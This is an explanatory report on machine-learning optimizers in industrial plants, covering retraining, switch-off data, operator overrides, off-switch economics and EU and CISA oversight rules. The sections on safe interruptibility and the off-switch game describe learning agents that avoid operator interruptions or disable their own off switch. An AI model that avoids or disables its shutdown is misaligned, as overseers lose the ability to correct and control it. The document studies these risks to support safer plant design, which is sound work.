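James and colleagues' evidence is a chart of two models that predicted NOx from the fuel and air settings. The two were equally accurate at first. The software then retuned one every night and left the other frozen. Over the seven days shown, the retuned model followed the measured NOx more closely. James and colleagues give no error figures and don't say how long the other model had been frozen. The chart compares only predictions, so it doesn't show whether retuning improved the boiler's performance or made operators more willing to leave the optimizer on.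 Operators did leave it on for a growing share of the time, but there was no boiler with a frozen optimizer for comparison.

"Within weeks" is much faster than the two or three years it often takes for neglected MPCs to fall out of use. NeuCo had a reason to stress the problem because it was selling the remedy, but the difference may be partly real. An MPC corrects its forecast against measurements about once a minute, which masks much of the model's error. The combustion optimizer searched its model for the best settings, so a small error in the model's slope could move a damper in the wrong direction.

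DeepMind and Trane's cooling optimizer retrained daily, with about 300 new samples each time. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lost efficiency over months or years as their heat exchangers fouled, then regained it immediately after cleaning. Recalibrating a temperature sensor also made its readings jump. Daily retraining can follow slow fouling, but after a sudden change, most of the training data no longer match the plant.

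The energy savings grew during the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models may have improved with more data, but also mention software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for optimization. The trials were too short to test these explanations separately.

### Chemical plants mostly freeze their policies

In chemical plants and refineries, engineers seem to freeze a policy and replace it occasionally. The basic reason, according to Durkin and colleagues, is that running a partly trained policy on a production plant is unsafe and too expensive. Companies therefore train policies on a simulator or past data.

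PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that the policy at Yokkaichi resumed work after a routine shutdown without retraining, although Yokogawa also describes a new version from April 2022. The plant's staff later said they were building another version, which they hoped would hold the column's level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and that they would return to the current version if the new one didn't work. People therefore decide when the optimizer's behaviour changes, as in ordinary version control.

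Imubit's descriptions are harder to reconcile. Tan writes that its technology "continuously learns", and criticizes linear MPC for taking weeks to months to update. But Buenemann explained in 2024 that Imubit works out the policy offline. When a unit moves to a new operating regime, retraining typically requires at least a couple of months of new data, then up to two weeks of work. A refinery that modifies its crude unit could therefore run an outdated policy for more than two months, or leave the optimizer off. Imubit may retrain faster now, or "continuously" may refer to the new set points that a fixed policy sends every few minutes.

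Researchers are working on quicker updates. *Staying Alive*, which has a co-author from ExxonMobil, proposes adjusting only the network parameters that contribute most to the error. In four case studies, this was at least as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning, and each update took much less time. The method assumes slow drift that leaves the structure of the process unchanged, so it would not be enough after a plant adds new equipment. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the policy itself on data from the running process, but its case study is a simulated reactor.

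### What retraining costs

Retraining requires collecting new data. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (Rebello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide by cycling beds of adsorbent between high and low pressure. A neural model predicted the unit's performance, and an optimizer searched the model for the best settings. When the share of carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, methane purity fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. The model had no input for feed composition, so it could not account for the change. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 43 samples taken near the current settings, the optimizer found settings that gave a purity of 90.3% and met the specification.

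Collecting even 43 samples is slow, because each requires the unit to settle at new settings, which takes tens to hundreds of cycles. If a cycle lasted ten minutes and the unit needed 50 cycles to settle, collecting the samples would take about 15 days. During that time, operators would see the optimizer change settings for no visible benefit.

The timing of the samples also matters. In another simulation the adsorbent gradually lost capacity. The software added up the deviations in purity since the last optimization and triggered retraining before the product failed its specification. But when the researchers spread the new samples over the whole remaining decline in capacity, the retrained model led the unit into infeasible operation. A model retrained on samples taken at the final capacity kept purity above 92.4% once the unit had settled. A real plant can't sample its future condition,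 so it would probably have to retrain the model repeatedly as capacity fell.

At Baldwin, the optimizer tested settings one at a time on the working boiler, then moved them all together, each in the direction that had helped. This produced good training data. But James and colleagues also show an unsuccessful test, in which the optimizer moved a damper and NOx either did not respond or rose. To an operator watching the NOx reading, this would have looked like a mistake. An on-screen message that the optimizer was running a test might have helped, and so might a rule against testing during upsets.

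**Changing behaviour.** Operators can get used to a fixed policy even if they can't explain it, as they seem to have done at Yokkaichi. Retraining can undo some of that familiarity. If operators have learned that the optimizer cuts steam before it lowers the top temperature, a new version that does the reverse will look faulty. Nightly retraining makes many changes, most of them probably too small to notice. A quarterly update may make a large one, but an engineer can tell each shift about it beforehand.

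**Checking each version.** Selecting models by their accuracy on recent data, as at Baldwin, is not enough, because an accurate model can still ignore the optimizer's actions, as early versions of the cooling model did. Engineers would have to repeat Luo and colleagues' tests for that fault on every new version. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in conditions missing from the latest data. A column model retrained through a mild autumn might do badly on the first freezing night, so engineers should also test it on old winter data. Lademann and colleagues add that when an energy system changes, engineers may have to update the simulator, retrain the policy and search again for suitable training settings. A plant that could not spare an engineer to maintain its MPC may not have one for this work.

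### The data that a switch-off removes

While an optimizer is off, the plant records only what the fallback control or the operators do, and those hours are unlikely to be typical. Suppose feed changes take up 10% of the year, and operators switch the optimizer off for 90% of that time but never otherwise. In a year, the optimizer would run for about 88 hours during feed changes and 7,884 hours during steady operation, so only about 1% of the data on its own actions would come from the conditions in which operators trusted it least.

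Data from the fallback controller can fill some of the gap, but a model may learn little from them. In the cooling trials, the old controller had produced about ten times as much data as the optimizer, but those data were repetitive. A model trained on both datasets could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so Luo and colleagues trained only on the optimizer's data.

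Manual operation varies more, but operators add steam when the impurity is rising, so a model trained on their records may associate extra steam with a dirtier product. Clamping also removes information, even though the optimizer stays on. If a temperature can move by only half a degree, the data contain almost no evidence of what happens when it moves by five.

Deleting the hours around a switch-off doesn't solve the problem. If the optimizer pushes the column towards flooding and the operator stops it in time, the record contains a risky move but no flood. Deleting everything after the switch-off may make that move look successful. Engineers would do better to keep the record, label the intervention and ask the operator for the reason, which may be a limit that nobody gave the optimizer.

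### Can an optimizer learn from being switched off?

An optimizer that keeps learning on the plant might treat switch-offs as part of the process and change its behaviour to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to prevent this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the goal of that work as a learner that neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

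Their two-state example translates to the column. In state 1, the column runs at cautious settings, and staying there earns a reward of 0.9 per step. Pushing harder earns 1 and takes the column to state 2, where pushing again also earns 1. But in state 2 the operator intervenes half the time and forces a move that earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, pushing at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying cautious is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. With interruptions, pushing is worth at most 1.75:

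$$1+0.5\times(0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0)+\frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5}=1.75$$

An optimizer that counts the interruptions will therefore stay in state 1, where the operator never intervenes.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard RL methods that estimate Q(s, a), the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

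Here r is the reward just earned and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in that state, whatever happens next. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including one that the operator forces. Suppose the current estimates for state 2 are 2 for pushing and 1 for the forced move. The targets for pushing in state 1 are then:

| | Operator doesn't intervene | Operator intervenes | Average |
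|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Q-learning still learns to push, while Sarsa learns to choose the cautious settings. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also showed how to repair Sarsa by computing its target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

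Whether a learning method ignores interruptions depends on the objective it is designed to satisfy, not on whether it is "off-policy", meaning able to learn about one policy while following another. People often say Q-learning ignores interruptions because it is off-policy, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that a version of Sarsa that learns on-policy ignores them too. In a small simulated world where the learner could disable its own off switch, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and a method that searched directly for the highest reward disabled it. A plant optimizer that can only write set points can't disable its off switch, but it could still learn to avoid the states in which operators intervene.

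The proof for Q-learning and Sarsa assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state forever. It does not cover a neural network controlling a column with continuous temperatures. It also requires interruptions to fail sometimes during learning, which no plant would accept in a master switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a learner interrupted every time might never find the best policy, so the probability that an interruption takes effect can approach 1 only gradually.

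Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct, which may not be true in a plant. If the designers left flooding out of the reward, the operator's intervention is the only sign that pushing harder is dangerous, and Q-learning does not learn from it. The optimizer would push the column towards flooding again the next day, and the operator would switch it off again. Safe interruptibility could therefore lead to more switch-offs unless an engineer finds out why operators intervene and corrects the reward or the limits.

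A policy trained offline and then frozen can't learn from being switched off, so the problem doesn't arise while it is running. Orseau and Armstrong also note that engineers can train a policy first and add the interruptions afterwards. The policy at Yokkaichi learned on a simulator, so it would have had no experience of a worried operator switching it off.

Operator interruptions can still affect the optimizer's next version if engineers retrain it on plant records. Suppose operators have always stepped in before the column flooded. A process model trained on records that don't label these interventions may predict that the column recovers by itself. A policy trained on that model would run the column closer to flooding than the old policy did. Replacing Sarsa with Q-learning would not help, because the error is in the process model.

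## Is a switch-off a safety check or a hidden failure of adoption?

A single switch-off can be both a safety check and a hidden failure of adoption. Suppose the gas analyser on a distillation column fails and the operator switches off the optimizer, which is now working from a wrong purity reading. That is a sensible precaution. But if a technician repairs the analyser the next morning and the optimizer is still off six weeks later, keeping it off had no safety benefit for most of that time.

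### The case for each view

The best argument for an off switch is that operators learn things that sensors don't detect. A colleague outside may have heard a pump knocking, or a maintenance crew may be about to open a line. Engineers can write limits only for dangers they foresee, but an operator can also respond to unforeseen ones. Even Boder, who wants plants to keep their controllers on, accepts that operators may take over during a major disturbance or a shutdown, much as a driver turns off cruise control in a traffic jam. On this view, managers should worry if nobody ever switches the optimizer off, because the operators may have stopped watching it.

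The opposing view is that a switch-off is a hidden failure of adoption. When operators clamp limits one at a time, as they did on Boder's catalytic cracker, nobody has to justify the result. The optimizer still counts as installed, so managers may go on reporting savings that the plant no longer makes, and nobody corrects whatever first worried the operators. The plant can even become less safe, because the next crew may assume that the optimizer is keeping the column away from flooding when an old clamp prevents it from doing so.

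A switch-off works as a safety check only if the operator has relevant information that the optimizer lacks. The fallback control also has to be safe under current conditions, and the operator has to be able to run the unit with it. Someone also has to record the event and find the cause, or the same move by the optimizer will probably lead to another switch-off.

Operators may lose the ability to run the unit themselves as the optimizer improves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. If a column runs all year with five crews and the optimizer's service factor is 86%, each crew runs the column without it for about 245 hours a year. At 99%, each crew gets about 18 hours, or one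 and a half 12-hour shifts. A plant with a very successful optimizer may therefore need to schedule practice without it, and should log those hours separately so that they don't look like distrust.

### When does stopping pay?

Suppose an RL optimizer makes 1,000 unusual moves in a year, of which 20 are harmful. Operators stop 80% of the harmful moves and 10% of the harmless ones. That gives 16 justified switch-offs and 98 needless ones:

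$$\frac{16}{16+98}\approx 14\%$$

If the moves are harder to explain and operators stop 20% of the harmless ones, needless switch-offs rise to 196 and the share of switch-offs that are justified falls to about 8%. In both cases the operators catch four out of five harmful moves. Most of their switch-offs are needless because harmful moves are rare.

These rates are invented, but Senoner and colleagues measured similar ones when factory inspectors and radiologists overruled an AI's predictions. The table applies their results to the same 1,000 moves.

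| Who decides | Harmful moves stopped | Harmless moves stopped | Justified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the example | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| The same operators, with more opaque moves | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| Factory inspectors, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 21% |
| Factory inspectors, with heat map | 96.9% | 1.4% | 59% |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 4% |
| Radiologists, with heat map | 50.8% | 17.9% | 5% |

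Inspecting a picture is very different from running a column, so the table gives only a rough idea of the possible range. It also shows that the radiologists' justified share rose slightly with the heat map even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, so a plant shouldn't judge its operators by that share alone.

Nor does a low share prove that operators are too cautious, because a harmful move can cost far more than a harmless one earns. Let p be the chance that a move is harmful, B the benefit lost by stopping a harmless move, and H the loss avoided by stopping a harmful one. Stopping pays when the expected loss avoided is greater than the expected benefit given up:

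$$pH>(1-p)B\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

For example, suppose the optimizer earns $100 an hour on the column and a flood costs $11,000. If the operator leaves the optimizer off for ten hours, B is $1,000. Stopping a harmful move prevents the flood but also gives up ten hours of earnings, so H is $10,000. The threshold is then 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. The operators' switch-offs save money on average when the justified share is 14%, but lose money when the extra opacity lowers it to 8%.

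The threshold depends heavily on how long the optimizer stays off. If the operator turns it back on after two hours, B is only $200 and the threshold is below 2%, so it makes sense to stop almost any move that looks worrying. After five days the plant has given up $12,000, more than the flood would have cost, so preventing one flood can't justify a switch-off that long, however likely the flood was. A plant may therefore gain more by getting the optimizer back on quickly than by urging operators not to switch it off.

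This calculation assumes that switching to manual control is safe. If the switch has a 5% chance of flooding the column, the threshold rises from 9% to about 14%, which cancels the gain even for the better operators.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed when a machine should let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person. It can announce the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the switch. Or it can switch itself off. The action has a value U to the person, which the robot doesn't know exactly, and being off is worth zero. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, so it should wait if Δ is positive:

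$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The first term is the average value of waiting. The second is the average value of acting or of switching itself off, whichever is higher.

The column example fits this model. An unusual move has a 98% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 2% chance of losing $10,000, compared with having the optimizer off.

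| Who decides | Average value of an unusual move |
|---|---|
| Optimizer acts without waiting | $780 |
| Operator who always judges correctly | $980 |
| Operator who stops 80% of harmful and 10% of harmless moves | $842 |
| Operator who stops 80% of harmful and 20% of harmless moves | $744 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never loses by waiting for a person who always judges correctly, and that it gains by waiting if it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. If the person can make mistakes, waiting can be worse than acting, as in the last row.

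They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

In this formula, π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth most when the robot is unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad ones. An operator who switches the optimizer off at the start of every night shift, whatever it is doing, makes π′ zero. That switch-off carries no information about the optimizer's moves, so in the formula it is equivalent to a random power cut.

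At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Plant operators are skilled adults, but one who missed the training or is relying on a faulty analyser may also be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. The remedy in a plant is to train the operator and fix the analyser, which gives the optimizer more reason to wait for the operator's decision and leaves the switch in place.

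Another reason to keep the switch is that the robot calculates Δ from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion. An RL optimizer is most likely to be overconfident in conditions missing from its training data, where an experienced operator may also have the most to add.

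The game leaves out much that matters in a plant. It covers a single decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the person, whereas a plant optimizer could wait for a laboratory result. Being off is always worth zero, so the game leaves out the risk of handing control back to operators. Present-day plant optimizers also don't choose whether to obey the switch, because engineers decide that during design. The game is more useful to those engineers, who have to decide which moves should wait for an operator's approval.

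### What the operator adds to automatic protection

An operator's off switch is usually one of several protections. Control Global reports that ENEOS had a rule that the AI should never be the only safety barrier.

| Protection | When it acts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on moves | Before a move reaches the plant | Harmful combinations of permitted moves |
| Automatic return to fallback control | When a reading leaves its range or the optimizer fails | A wrong reading that looks normal |
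| Interlock | When equipment approaches a dangerous state | Slow losses of money or quality |
| Operator's switch | When someone notices or expects trouble | Fast faults, and slow ones that look normal |

CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Automatic protections can act faster than operators, so CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI.

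Better automatic limits also change how readily operators should intervene. Suppose new limits block 18 of the 20 harmful moves in the example. If operators still stop 80% of harmful moves and 10% of harmless ones, they will make an average of 1.6 justified switch-offs and 98 needless ones. Fewer than 2% will be justified, which is below the 9% threshold, so the operators now intervene too often even though their judgement is as good as before. However, no engineer anticipated the two harmful moves that still get through, and they could be unusually expensive. If each would cost more than about $61,000, intervening this often would still be worthwhile.

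Real incidents would be better evidence than invented rates, but successful overrides are hard to recognize because the flood or shutdown they prevented never happened. None of the accounts of RL optimizers in working plants describes an override in enough detail to judge whether it helped. The old rules did better on the heating network in Darmstadt, so returning to them there would probably have been right.

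Other cases suggest that taking over can do harm. If an operator at the Baldwin coal plant had switched off the soot-blowing optimizer, they might have lost its warning about the uncleaned part of the boiler. In Abbas and colleagues' simulated formaldehyde plant, departing from the AI's advice was associated with worse outcomes. It may not have caused them, because people who were already struggling may have departed further from the advice.

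Plants could produce better evidence by reviewing each switch-off. Engineers could simulate what would have happened if the operator had left the optimizer on, and check whether the column would have flooded. They should also ask the operator what prompted the decision, because the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy, and the simulator would probably not show a problem such as a knocking pump.

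### What the law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some in critical infrastructure. These requirements don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, override or reverse their output, and bring them to a halt "in a safe state". On a distillation column, freezing the last set points might not be safe, so a developer would probably have to provide fallback control as well as a stop button. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's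 output.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must suspend a system if they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow its instructions, and they must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But neither article requires anyone to record why an operator intervened, or to check that the system was turned back on. A plant could probably comply while its operators clamped the optimizer until it did nothing. Six months of logs would also cover too little time to show the kind of decline seen in linear controllers over two or three years.

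Most plant optimizers will probably fall outside these duties anyway. The critical-infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it leaves out most refineries and chemical works. Within the covered sectors, it includes only AI that serves as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, explains that a system intended solely for performance optimization or automation has no safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would further limit the category to companies that a member state has formally identified as critical.

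The amended definition of a safety component, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers components whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An optimizer that could overheat a boiler might therefore qualify even though its purpose is to save fuel. The European Commission's stricter draft would count an AI system in critical infrastructure only if the system performs a safety function, and would take account of any backup that could prevent the harm. An optimizer with reliable interlocks would therefore probably fall outside the oversight duties, while one that moves valves without independent protection is harder to classify.

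The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* excludes AI that forecasts demand to optimize an electricity grid from the category, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It includes AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights, which suggests that direct control can matter. None of its examples is an optimizer that writes set points in a power station or heating plant, so they don't settle whether such an optimizer belongs in the category.

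CISA's guidance is voluntary, but it covers critical infrastructure more broadly and deals more directly with disengagement. It advises owners to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their incident procedures. It also recommends that vendor contracts specify when operators can disable AI features, and that logs record the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of human users. Separate identities would help engineers tell an optimizer's moves from an operator's.

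CISA also recommends limiting AI's active control of a plant without a "human in the loop". Taken literally, this would be hard to apply to an optimizer that acts every five minutes, because an operator would have to approve 288 decisions a day. Google's operators found that kind of work too laborious in advisory mode, and tired operators might approve everything. But the guidance suggests intervention points based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. The optimizer could then act without approval within a familiar range, and an operator would have to approve any move outside it.

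### Locking the limits

Where operators are free to change limits, clamping can build up unnoticed. A few plants lock most limits, so operators who dislike what the optimizer is doing can't weaken it gradually and have to switch it off. Boder points out that this forces the engineers to deal with the problem properly, but adds that locking can make good operators less creative in managing constraints.

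Locking the limits makes disengagement easier to see, but it also makes each precaution more expensive. Suppose a pump vibrates above a certain flow, and the flow is one of ten variables that each contribute $10 an hour to the optimizer's earnings. With unlocked limits, the operator can cap the flow and give up at most $10 an hour. With locked limits, the operator has to switch off the whole optimizer and give up $100 an hour. If the precaution lasts ten hours and a pump failure would cost $11,000, the probability of failure that justifies acting rises from about 1% to 9%. Some operators will wait until they are surer of the danger, and others will switch off far more than they need to.

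It may be better to leave most limits unlocked and make every restriction visible. The DCS could require a reason whenever an operator narrows a limit beyond a set amount, show the change to the next crew, and prompt operators at each handover to confirm that the restriction is still needed. It shouldn't restore the old limit automatically, because the original problem, such as a vibrating pump, may still be there. An engineer could review any restriction that lasts more than a week and either fix the cause or make the new limit permanent.

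Whether such a system works depends on how managers use the records. If they reprimand operators for needless switch-offs, operators may give false reasons or hesitate when they should act. In the first example, the operators' caution was worthwhile overall even though about six switch-offs in seven were needless. A manager who tried to prevent the needless ones could easily prevent some justified ones too.
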